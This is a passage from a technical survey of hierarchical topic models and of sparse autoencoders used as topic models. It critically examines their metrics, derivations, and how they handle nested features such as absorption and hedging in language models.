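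Chen and colleagues build their tree from the bottom up. A stick-breaking process chooses among the leaves, and a matrix between neighbouring levels gives the probability that each upper topic is the parent of each lower one. A low temperature pushes these probabilities toward 0 or 1, so nearly every topic has a single parent, whether or not the documents support that structure. They also found that the model of Isonuma and colleagues produced more specific topics at the second level than at the third, which contradicts part of the earlier result.

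### Deeper trees

Most of these models stop at three levels. Eshima and Mochihashi (2023), in *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, explain why deeper trees tend to break into tiny topics. They start from the tree-structured stick-breaking of Adams and colleagues, where each level divides its parent's share again by the same rule. The expected share of a topic at level $\ell$ from this sideways division is roughly $1/(2\gamma+1)^\ell$, which shrinks exponentially. Their model, ihLDA, multiplies $\gamma$ by the parent's share, so a small parent splits into fewer, relatively larger pieces. Their approximation then becomes $1/(2\gamma\ell+1)$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the shares are:

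| Level | Original rule | ihLDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 9% |

This change to the prior affects the size of the tree. On BBC news articles, ihLDA found 38 topics with a limit of three levels and 85 without a fixed limit, counting only topics with at least 100 words. The tree without a fixed limit reached six levels, but under this prior that is not evidence that BBC news has six levels of subject matter.

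Eshima and Mochihashi also had people judge the links between topics. In one task, workers saw four child topics and two possible parents, each represented by four words, and assigned the children to the parents. In another, they sorted word sets from sibling topics, which they couldn't do if the siblings repeated each other. On both tasks and on word intrusion, ihLDA was statistically indistinguishable from the best competing model. Hierarchical LDA also did well, which Eshima and Mochihashi attribute to its many very specific topics (517 for about 2,200 articles).

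Their automatic scores favour ihLDA more clearly, but its lead on one of them, tree diversity, is hard to interpret. They define tree diversity as a weighted average of the fraction of distinct words among sibling topics, which cannot exceed 1, but most of the reported values are between 1.9 and 2.9. The calculation must therefore differ from the printed formula.

### Training for the score

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, try to improve the scores directly. They say that in earlier neural trees, some child topics are unrelated to their parents, others repeat them, and siblings repeat each other. Their model, TraCo, has a fixed number of topics at every level and two main parts.

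The first decides the links by optimal transport, the same lowest-cost movement of weight that transport alignment uses. Here the topics are points in a space, and the cost grows with the distance between them. Each child sends out an equal weight, and each parent must receive a set amount. Training then pulls children toward the parents that receive their weight. The set amounts stop a few parents from collecting nearly all the children, but they can force a bad link. If two parents must each receive half the weight and the children are soccer, hockey, tennis and baking, the lowest-cost plan sends one sport to the same parent as baking.

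The second part makes each level reconstruct the documents separately. While one level does so, the model supplies the top words of the levels directly above and below it, so this level's topics gain less by repeating them. On papers from the NeurIPS conference, the results with and without each part were:

| Model | Parent–child coherence | Parent–child diversity | Sibling diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
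| HyperMiner, an earlier model | −0.084 | 0.771 | 0.808 |
| TraCo | 0.077 | 0.958 | 0.972 |
| TraCo without optimal transport | −0.033 | 0.920 | 0.710 |
| TraCo without separate reconstruction | −0.083 | 0.772 | 0.907 |

Diversity is high when topics share few top words. Without separate reconstruction, TraCo's two parent–child scores are almost the same as HyperMiner's. Wu and colleagues explain that HyperMiner's upper topics are linear combinations of its lowest ones, which makes them mixture parents. They regard the resulting similarity between parents and children as a defect, but it is one only if parents should hold different words from their children. TraCo has a training term that discourages shared words, so its high diversity shows that the term works but is little evidence that the links match the documents.

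### The same model in different papers

Results from different papers can disagree even for the same model, score and collection. For 20 Newsgroups, three papers report:

| Model and score | Chen and colleagues | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Topic uniqueness, model of Isonuma and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.80 (Eshima and Mochihashi) |
| Topic uniqueness, model of Chen and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.68 (Eshima and Mochihashi) |
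| Cross-level coherence, model of Chen and colleagues | 0.122 | −0.089 (Wu and colleagues) |

Topic uniqueness is high when few topics share top words. The two models' ranking on this measure reverses between papers, and the cross-level coherence changes sign. The papers prepared the text differently, and Eshima and Mochihashi dropped topics with fewer than 100 words, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Such choices can evidently affect the scores more than the choice of model does.

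Metrics with the same name may also use different formulas. *A Multifacet Hierarchical Sentiment-Topic Model with Application to Multi-Brand Online Review Analysis* (2025) reports hierarchical affinities of 4.8 and 4.6 for its model, which are too high to be average cosine similarities, since those cannot exceed 1.

### Why trees fit in hyperbolic space

The number of nodes at each level of a tree can grow exponentially with depth. If every node has three children, the tenth level below the root has 59,049 nodes. On a flat sheet, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63, so placing these nodes around it would crowd unrelated branches together. In the hyperbolic plane, a surface that curves like a saddle at every point, a circle of the same radius has a circumference of about 69,000.

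The Poincaré ball represents this kind of space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. The distance between points $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = \text{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is ordinary length and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The denominator approaches zero near the edge, so small steps there cover large distances.

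Distances in a tree follow its branches. To get from soccer to baking, one has to go up to their common ancestor and down again. Hyperbolic distances come close to this. Put the ancestor at the centre of the ball and two descendants at equal distances from it, in directions at right angles to each other:

| Ordinary distance from the centre | Hyperbolic distance between the points | Hyperbolic route through the centre |
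|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 5.20 | 5.89 |
| 0.99 | 9.89 | 10.59 |
| 0.999 | 14.51 | 15.20 |

In flat space, the direct route is always 29% shorter. In hyperbolic space, it soon saves a nearly constant 0.69, which matters less and less as the distances grow. One can therefore embed a tree in hyperbolic space with as little relative distortion as desired by making all its links long enough.

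This makes the space good for drawing a tree but doesn't show that the data contain one. An algorithm can place any set of topics in the ball, including a list with no hierarchy. Some will end up nearer the centre than others, and a reader may mistake those for the general topics. The space is also almost Euclidean close to the centre, so it can represent data without a hierarchy.

Word correlations allow a more direct check for tree structure before any embedding. In the latent tree example, the four words have distances of about 0.45 within each sport and 1.14 between sports. The words can form two pairs in three ways, and the distances within the pairs add up to 0.89, 2.28 and 2.28. For any four words in a tree, the two largest of these sums are equal. Data that clearly violate this rule for many sets of four words do not have tree distances. Passing is weaker evidence of a hierarchy,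 because a flat set of equally distant words also passes, with three equal sums.

### Two hyperbolic topic models

HyperMiner, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, places both words and topics in hyperbolic space and learns the lowest topics first. It links levels the same way as SawETM, an earlier neural model, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the geometry adds. In tests by Wu and colleagues, HyperMiner's parent–child coherence on the NeurIPS papers was −0.084, slightly higher than SawETM's −0.093. On Wikipedia articles HyperMiner scored slightly lower, at −0.207 compared with −0.190. The models may differ in other ways, but these scores show little benefit from hyperbolic space.

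Shahid, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *HyHTM*, use the geometry differently. They take hyperbolic word vectors that someone has already trained on Wikipedia, then build the tree from the top:

1. Add weight in each document for words close to the ones it contains.
2. Factorize the resulting matrix into ten topics and assign each document to its strongest topic.
3. Within each topic, give more weight to words near the topic's own words in hyperbolic space, and zero weight to words near none of them.
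4. Factorize again, and repeat until the tree reaches its maximum depth or a branch has too few documents.

With ten children per topic, the three levels have up to 10, 100 and 1,000 topics, whatever the collection is about. HyHTM had the highest parent–child coherence on all eight collections in the paper, but the highest coherence within topics on only three, including one tie. The third step pushes children toward words related to their parent, so it should raise the parent–child score almost automatically.

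An experiment with ordinary Euclidean word vectors separates this step from the geometry. Parent–child coherence was:

| Method | 20 Newsgroups | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CluHTM, an earlier method without the reweighting | 0.127 | 0.085 |
| HyHTM with Euclidean vectors | 0.240 | 0.113 |
| HyHTM with hyperbolic vectors | 0.287 | 0.123 |

About 70% of the improvement on each collection appeared without hyperbolic vectors. The hierarchical information in those vectors comes from Wikipedia, not from the newsgroup messages or reviews. Shahid and colleagues warn that the method may do poorly on collections where words are related differently than in Wikipedia. In scientific journals, for example, "topic" has a special relation to "hierarchy".

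### Language models as builders and judges

Large language models bring in even more outside knowledge, and *TopicMerge* (2026) describes several ways to use them. TopicGPT finds and summarizes topics through a conversation with the model. ClusterLLM builds a tree with ordinary hierarchical clustering, then asks the language model questions about pairs and uses the answers to choose which level of the tree the analyst sees.

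Researchers also use language models to judge topics. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites a 2024 study by de Melo and Merialdo, in which a language model's interpretations came closer to human annotators' as the instructions became more detailed. This is encouraging for labelling topics, but the result depends on the prompt. The same study found that LDA's topics had higher coherence, while the language model's topics had more stable scores.

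Even if a language model agreed with people, that would not make it a good judge of whether a tree is correct. In the documents on the hockey club's website described earlier, hockey is above sports. A judge who knows that hockey is a sport would probably mark this tree as wrong. The same judge might approve a tree with sports above hockey that an algorithm had taken from Wikipedia vectors. Eshima and Mochihashi similarly note that their own method's trees need not match the hierarchy readers expect.

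Other recent work focuses more on how people will use the tree. *CobwebTM* (2026) presents a hierarchical model for collections that keep growing, and criticizes neural models for training on a fixed batch with a constrained structure. Ruscitti (2026), in *A Categorical Description of Hierarchical Topic Modelling*, treats a topic hierarchy as a database of documents. Each topic corresponds to a fuzzy set, in which a document can be a partial member. A database can be useful if people find what they are looking for, even if another arrangement would represent the same documents equally well.

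### Readable trees and recovered trees

Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each ran their models five times and reported average scores. These averages don't show whether soccer had the same parent topic in every run. Two runs can produce different trees with equally good coherence and specialization, so a reader who saw only one tree would have no reason to doubt it. Comparing the links in the existing fitted trees would need no new data.

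Even full agreement would not show that the tree is correct. Showing that requires documents generated from a known tree, which Blei and colleagues used for hierarchical LDA in 2003. TraCo, HyHTM, ihLDA and the two tree-structured neural models were tested only on real collections. Their scores are evidence about how readable the trees are, but don't establish whether any of these models would recover the tree that generated a set of documents.

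## Sparse autoencoders used as topic models, 2024 to 2026

A neural network can summarize a document as one list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Since 2024, researchers have trained SAEs on such embeddings and found that many latents correspond to recognizable themes. Girrbach and Akata argue that an SAE is a topic model because its training objective follows from a version of LDA for embeddings. Other researchers use SAE latents as the vocabulary of an ordinary topic model, or arrange them in families from general to specific.

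### A version of LDA for embeddings

Girrbach and Akata call their version the continuous topic model. It follows LDA step by step:

| Step | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic proportions $\theta$ | draw from a Dirichlet distribution | the same |
| Number of parts | $N$ words, from a Poisson distribution | $N$ contributions, from a Poisson distribution |
| Each part | draw a topic, then a word | draw a topic, then a direction $w_n$ close to the topic's own and a strength $\lambda_n$ |
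| Document | the word counts | the sum of the contributions, plus noise |

The embedding is therefore

$$D = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n w_n + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose an article has two soccer contributions with strengths 0.5 and 0.3 and one finance contribution with strength 0.4. If the directions match their topics exactly, the embedding is 0.8 times the soccer direction plus 0.4 times the finance direction, plus noise. The model needs strengths because an embedding can have any length, while topic proportions always sum to one.

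### From the topic model to the SAE objective

The derivation rests on three assumptions:

1. A document has a very large number of contributions, each very small, and their total stays finite.
2. All contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction.
3. For a given $\theta$, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

Let $a_k$ be the total strength of topic $k$, and let the columns of $W$ be the topic directions. The second assumption turns the embedding into $Wa + \varepsilon$, which has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction. The first and third give the sum of all strengths, $s$, a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$ and rate $\beta$. The authors then write each weight as $a_k = s\theta_k$ and look for the most probable $s$ and $\theta$ given the embedding. These minimize

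$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa\rVert^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the $\alpha_k$ are the Dirichlet parameters. If $\kappa$ and all the $\alpha_k$ equal 1, both logarithmic terms disappear. The proportions sum to one, so $s$ is the sum of the weights, and what remains is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_k a_k.$$

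Bricken and colleagues used this SAE objective, whose second term is called the L1 penalty. An SAE's encoder only approximates the minimum, because it computes the weights in one pass instead of solving this problem for each document.

Many newer SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest weights instead of using an L1 penalty. For these, Girrbach and Akata need a further approximation, which replaces the prior on the weights with a hard limit on how many can be positive.

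### Problems with the derivation

The derivation uses two incompatible values of $\kappa$. A document's actual topic shares vary around $\theta$, and the derivation omits this variation because it is small when $\kappa$ is large. It then sets $\kappa$ to 1 to get the penalty. At that value, if $\theta$ gives two topics half each, one topic supplies more than 90% of the total strength in 41% of documents.

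The result also depends on whether we look for the most probable $s$ and $\theta$ or the most probable weights $a_k$. Using the weights adds another logarithmic term, which comes from the change of variables. The L1 penalty then appears when $\kappa$ equals the number of topics, and each weight has its own exponential distribution. With $\kappa = 1$, the most probable weights would all be zero, whatever the embedding.

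Neither version generates sparse documents. If the Dirichlet parameters are all 1 and there are 3,072 topics (the dictionary size in the paper's main experiments), every topic has a positive share of each document, and the largest share averages about 0.3%. Zeros appear in an SAE's activations only because training optimizes for a single most probable solution. Dirichlet parameters below 1 would favour documents with a few dominant topics, but they would add a term to the training objective that ordinary SAEs lack.

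Even a correct derivation would not show that the latents are identifiable. Suppose two topics have directions at right angles, and every document lies within 20 degrees of the line midway between them. Two latents along the true directions reconstruct the documents exactly, but so do two latents 20 degrees either side of the midline. For a document of length 1 on the midline, the weights add up to 1.41 with the true directions and 1.06 with the narrower pair. The penalty favors the smaller sum, so it selects the narrower pair, as the smallest-figure rule did for the three sports documents. It selects the true directions only if some documents are almost entirely about one topic.

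Girrbach and Akata say that the third assumption restricts their result to SAEs with independent features. They leave hierarchical SAEs, and the hierarchical topic models these might lead to, for future work. Strictly, the assumption applies only to documents with the same $\theta$, where it follows from the Poisson counts. Nesting conflicts instead with the prior on $\theta$, which makes all proportions equally likely even though a nested soccer feature never appears without sports.

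The penalty has no term that links a child to its parent. If sports and soccer both have weight 1 and their directions are at right angles, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2, while one latent for the combination incurs 1.41. Both options reconstruct the document perfectly, so the most probable solution for documents about soccer under the continuous topic model can be feature absorption.

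### Turning latents into topics

An SAE has thousands of latents and no word distributions, so Girrbach and Akata add two steps after training. They call the complete method SAE-TM.

In the first step, they learn a word distribution $B_k$ for each latent. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is

$$p(w \mid d) = 0.3\,P_0(w) + 0.7\sum_k \theta_{dk}\,B_k(w),$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the latent's share of the document's total activation and $P_0$ is a background distribution of generally frequent words. The background has the same purpose as the one that Chemudugunta and colleagues used in 2006, but here its weight is the same for every document. The exact weight hardly matters. For values from 0.1 to 0.9, intrusion accuracy with 50 topics stayed between 52.7% and 56.3%.

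The kind of parent this step produces depends on how the SAE handles nested features. The sports latent can take the general sports words and become a shared-vocabulary parent if it is active along with the soccer latent. If the soccer latent has absorbed the sports latent, it has to supply "team" as well as "pitch".

The second step merges latents into a chosen number of topics. It represents each latent as the average of standard word vectors for its most probable words, then clusters the latents with k-means. A merged topic's word distribution is the average of its latents' distributions, weighted by how active each latent is, which makes the topic a mixture parent. An analyst can change the number of topics without retraining the SAE, but k-means computes each set of clusters separately, so a set of 100 topics need not subdivide a set of 50. Girrbach and Akata present the latents inside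 a merged topic as a finer level of detail but do not test whether those latents belong together in the data.

### Results on five text collections

Girrbach and Akata compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models on newsgroup messages, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. Phi-4, a language model, acted as the judge. It rated how well a topic's top 20 words belong together, from 0 to 100, and tried to find an intruder among six words, where guessing would succeed 17% of the time. Averaged over the five collections, the scores were:

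| | SAE-TM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion accuracy, 50 topics | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| Intrusion accuracy, 500 topics | 40.5% | 31.8% |
| Coherence rating, 50 topics | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| Coherence rating, 500 topics | 71.2 | 59.6 |
| Diversity, 50 topics | 3.67 | 3.87 |
| Diversity, 500 topics | 3.57 | 3.70 |

Diversity here measures how far apart the top words of different topics are in a space of word vectors. SAE-TM ranked second on this measure for every number of topics tested. It ranked fourth or fifth on a simpler measure, how many top words are unique.

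CombinedTM, a model that uses both embeddings and word counts, had higher intrusion accuracy than SAE-TM at three of the five topic counts on the newsgroups and at four of five on the restaurant reviews. On the tweets, CombinedTM returned nearly identical topics and scored no better than chance, which lowered its average. With the tweets excluded, SAE-TM still had the higher average at 50 topics, 54.0% to 46.9%.

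Topics can have coherent words and still describe the documents poorly. Given a document and a topic that SAE-TM had marked as active in it, Phi-4 rated the topic relevant only 38% of the time. The figure for the next-best topic model was 29%. Girrbach and Akata suggest that active topics are often too broad for Phi-4 to match to a document.

These results support SAE-TM as a practical method more than the theory behind it. Merging latents whose words have similar vectors should by itself raise coherence, and no experiment replaced the SAE with another source of directions.

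### Latents in place of words

Another approach keeps an ordinary topic model but replaces words with SAE latents. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) run each document through the language model Gemma 2 and an existing SAE with about 16,000 latents. For each latent, they count the tokens, or pieces of text, on which it is strongly active. They then fit LDA to these counts as if they were word counts, so each topic is a distribution over latents, which have descriptions such as "references to government policies and legal regulations". They adapt two other topic models in the same way.

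A language model compared the topics that different models assigned to the same document. The versions that used latents beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons across eight collections, with the largest gains on poems, stories and short comments about emotions. On two of the collections, 68 people did a similar comparison task, and their rankings correlated with the language model's at 0.76 to 0.95.

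All these topics are flat, and LDA suits nested latents badly. It treats every count as a separate draw, but a parent latent and its child can both be active on the same token. The two will then tend to end up in the same topic, which doesn't show which one is more general. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that treating counts as separate draws has limitations. Their second model lets each latent be active at most once per token, but it still doesn't link parents to their children.

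In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of the documents they wanted to analyze and fitted LDA to the latents. On 20 Newsgroups, they matched each topic to a human category and scored the result with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match. LDA scored 0.68 with latents and 0.37 with words, and the best neural model scored 0.58. On Reuters news, LDA with words did slightly better on the version of F1 that gives common categories more weight.

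They also found that the latents that are easiest to label are not the best for estimating topic proportions. One language model labeled each latent, and another used the label to predict which documents would activate it. On 20 Newsgroups, allowing 32 active latents per document instead of 8 reduced the share of latents with reliable labels from 35% to 14%, but raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.66. Removing the latents with unreliable labels generally made the topic proportions worse, so a clear label is a poor test of whether a latent captures real structure in the documents.

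Joh and Yu respond by estimating the proportions from all the latents and describing the topics with only those that are reliably labeled. They do not test a hierarchy, although one of their collections, abstracts from the Web of Science, has finer human-assigned categories beneath the seven fields they use.

### Themes and steering

Girrbach and Akata conclude from their derivation that latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding. They also say that SAEs may be less suited to controlling a model through single latents, and they cite earlier studies in which steering with SAEs failed.

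The derivation does not support this conclusion, because it describes how to rebuild an embedding, not what a network does after someone changes one. A direction could be both a theme and a useful way to control the network.

Zheng and colleagues steered Gemma 2 toward a topic by adding a weighted sum of all the topic's latent directions to the model's activations. A judge shown equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts picked a steered one as the best match for the topic 84% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The full sum worked better than the topic's strongest latent alone, which fits the view that latents work best in combination. But strong steering made the text less natural, raising its perplexity under the unsteered model from about 6 to between 11 and 20 at the highest strength.

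However, single latents can be enough to steer a search. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts in astronomy and computer science. They changed a search query by switching off one active latent and switching on another, and a language model had to tell from the search results which latents had changed. At equal similarity to the original query, its accuracy was about 20% higher than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. This is evidence against a general claim that latents are unsuitable for control, although steering a search is easier than steering a model's behavior.

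### Families of latents

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for hierarchies among latents that are active on the same abstracts. They connected two latents if one was active on more than a tenth of the abstracts that activated the other. They kept the strongest connections that formed no loops, and pointed each one from the more common latent to the rarer one. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families.

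This procedure will return families from any sufficiently correlated latents. The direction of the links depends only on frequency. A nested feature is active only when its parent is, but a child in these families can be active without its parent most of the time.

The reported evidence for nesting is that children occur with their parent more often than with each other. The median ratio of parent-child to child-child co-occurrence was about 11 in the smallest astronomy SAE, but only 1.2 in the largest computer science SAE. Frequency alone can produce a high ratio. If all latents were active independently, a parent ten times as common as each of its children would have a ratio of 10. The threshold for a connection excludes most independent pairs, but the ratio still depends on frequency as well as nesting.

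A language model could usually predict from a family's description which abstracts would activate it, so the latents within many families do share a subject. This result does not test which latent is the parent. The authors judged most of the low-scoring families spurious and suggested using an astronomy thesaurus as a future check.

They tested whether latents split cleanly as SAEs grow by matching latents in their smallest SAE to the most similar ones in their largest, both directly and through a medium-sized SAE. If broad latents divided neatly into narrower ones, both routes would give the same matches. Apart from latents that recurred almost unchanged, the two sets of matches generally overlapped by 60% or less. One apparent split grouped "Luminous Blue Variables", a type of star, with "Lyman Break Galaxies" and a cosmological model, perhaps because their abbreviations (LBV, LBG and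 LTB) are similar.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test, using images instead of text. They used 500,000 images to link latents according to how often one is active when the other is, then scored the links on another 500,000. They checked whether children are more specific than their parents, whether siblings are similar, and whether a parent is active, and strongly enough, whenever its child is.

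Ordinary SAEs did well on the first two checks but produced mostly two-level hierarchies. The strengths of their parent and child latents were also inconsistent, since even when both were active, a stronger child tended to go with a weaker parent. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. An SAE with a built-in hierarchy kept parents active alongside their children, as its design requires, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. Only one type of SAE, trained to work at several levels of sparsity, produced many latents at deeper levels, and its levels differed clearly in specificity only between the top two.

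The hierarchies were similar in size across three training runs, which the paper takes as a sign of stability, but hierarchies of similar size can contain different links. The paper compares the links' scores with those of randomly chosen links, but not with scores from simulated data in which concepts are correlated without being hierarchical. Some links could therefore reflect concepts that only tend to appear together.

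Other links come from the network that produced the embeddings. One SAE placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under a single parent. The network had learned from images paired with text, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the word "pool".

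## What carries over to nested features in language models, 2024 to 2026

Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors along the directions of a parent feature and its child. As in the earlier example of sports and soccer, the L1 penalty favours feature absorption. The penalty on the input $p + c$ is 2 with separate latents along $p$ and $c$, but only $\sqrt{2}$ with one latent along $p + c$. The parent's latent then activates only on inputs where the parent appears without the child.

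The theory of topic models helps explain why absorption happens, but some of what makes topics recoverable has no counterpart in a language model.

### Absorption in small examples and in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also lowers the penalty. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent takes over:

| | Direction the encoder responds to | Direction the latent adds |
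|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

On the input $p + c$, the parent latent has weight $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has weight 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the total weight falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. In this proof, the child latent's direction grows longer than one. Rescaling it to length one makes the total $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls only from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion still holds but with a smaller saving.

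An SAE with four latents, trained on artificial data with four features, recovered all of them when the features were independent. When one feature (the child) could fire only with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not fire while the child was active, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

The researchers looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 using the first letters of tokens, for which the right answer is known. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. They compared both latents with the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained to detect an initial S. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the main latent, but it fires about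 five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction.

Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The child's latent had therefore taken over the parent's information, and the model was using that information.

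Absorption appeared in every SAE tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent dominates.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less room for absorption but creates another problem by mixing child features into the parent's latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with a single latent, a parent feature that fires on 25% of inputs, and a child that fires on a fifth of those. The latent's direction includes the child at about a quarter of the parent's strength, although ideally it would represent the parent alone.

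A short calculation gives almost the same number. If we ignore the SAE's offset, the single direction with the lowest squared error is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose components have the ratio 1 to 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the child never fires without the parent, so including it does not make the latent fire more often.

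The reconstruction error causes hedging, while the sparsity penalty causes absorption. Hedging requires only that features be correlated, not nested. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. When the SAE had enough latents for both features, it recovered them if they were correlated but not nested.

The researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking whether the old directions had moved along the new ones. They compared the result with a copy given the same extra training but no new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma 2, hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero.

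In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took its direction out of an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link a page to style sheets and other files. The older latent had included part of the style sheet latent, which is probably its child, much as a flat topic model with too few topics merges related topics.

### Pure inputs in place of anchor words

An anchor word is a coordinate of the data that is nonzero in only one topic. Each coordinate of an activation vector usually combines contributions from many features, so the nearest counterpart of an anchor word is a pure input, on which only one feature is active. Inputs that combine two features with nonnegative weights lie in a flat cone between the two feature directions, and pure inputs for either feature lie on its edges.

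A strictly nested child $c$ has no pure inputs, because every input that contains it also contains its parent $p$ and has the form $ap + bc$, with both weights positive. If the child is never more than $r$ times as strong as its parent, and sometimes reaches that ratio, the edges of the cone are $p$ and $p + rc$. When the two features always have equal strength, $r = 1$ and the edges are $p$ and $p + c$, which form the absorbed dictionary.

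The second edge differs from the child's true direction by an angle of $\arctan(1/r)$. It approaches $c$ only if $r$ can grow without limit, so that on some inputs the parent is vanishingly weak compared with the child. For any finite $r$, the L1 penalty prefers the edge to the true direction. The true dictionary costs $a + b$ for the input $ap + bc$, while a dictionary with latents along the two edges costs

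$$a + b\,\frac{\sqrt{1+r^2}-1}{r},$$

which is always less:

| Maximum ratio $r$ of child to parent | Angle between the edge and $c$ | Share of the child's cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 59% |
| 2 | 27° | 38% |
| 5 | 11° | 18% |
| 10 | 6° | 10% |
| 100 | 0.6° | 1% |

One of the absorption experiments is consistent with this account. When the parent's strength varied slightly around 1, the parent latent still had a weight of 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1. The published weights imply that the child latent pointed 38° away from $c$, which corresponds to a child-to-parent strength ratio of about 1.3. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, just beyond that ratio, the parent latent was inactive.

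Topic models avoid this problem because a document can draw almost entirely on a leaf topic, and Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem on topic trees relies on such documents. The token "short", however, always starts with S. A model may represent the letter more or less strongly, but there is no reason to expect that strength to approach zero.

Even with a few pure inputs, an SAE may not recover a feature's direction. In another of the absorption experiments, the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, so the child's direction was an edge of the cone. The published weights imply that the child's latent still pointed about 18° away from that direction. An anchor-word algorithm searches for extreme points even if they are rare, but an SAE minimizes an average loss, which rare inputs barely affect.

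The same geometry explains feature splitting, where several specific latents replace a general one:

| Inputs in the data | Edges of the cone | Likely result in a large SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone, child alone, or both | $p$ and $c$ | both features, if pure inputs are common enough |
| Parent alone, or parent with child | $p$ and $p + c$ | absorption |
| Parent always with one of several children | $p + c_1$, $p + c_2$, … | splitting, with no latent for the parent |

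Punctuation is an example of the last case, since every punctuation mark is a specific mark, such as a comma or a period. Adding any vector to the parent's direction $p$ and subtracting it from every child's direction leaves the inputs unchanged, so the data do not determine $p$.

When strengths are fixed, the activations cannot show whether features are nested. A parent feature along $p$ and a child feature along $c$ produce exactly the same activations as two features along $p$ and $p + c$ that never occur together. If the strengths of parent and child vary independently, the data contain extra information that methods such as independent component analysis can use, but the SAE objective does not. Freely varying topic shares were enough to recover topic trees with an anchor word at every node, but free variation is not enough for an SAE because no coordinate serves as an anchor.

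### Theorems about recovery

Pure inputs also appear in a guarantee for SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, with enough latents and a condition on how the feature directions overlap, the true features are the unique optimal solution in the limit of extreme sparsity. In that limit, nearly every input with any active feature has exactly one. Nested features don't fit this pattern, however rare they are, because every input that contains the child also contains the parent.

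*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) first addresses whether features are identifiable when they outnumber the dimensions. It then proves that its training algorithm, which adjusts the latents' biases, recovers every feature under a particular statistical model. Such a guarantee covers nested features only if the statistical model allows one feature to depend on another. As noted earlier, Nelson and colleagues' guarantee does not cover nested features.

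### Do SAEs return the same latents?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a unique, complete set of units that can't be divided further. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A latent that reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that increased the error carried information it already represented.

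Some latents in the larger SAEs captured information that the smaller SAEs missed, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The larger SAEs also spent part of their capacity on more specific versions of latents the smaller ones already had. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that latents can combine as well as split.

The researchers then trained another SAE on the dictionary directions themselves. This second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Such a split is not evidence of a hierarchy, because the latent could come from absorption or from a combination of features that are not nested. For example, an SAE can represent objects of three colors and three shapes with six latents, two active per object, or with nine latents such as "blue square", one active per object. The sparsity penalty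 favors the nine, although blue is not the parent of square.

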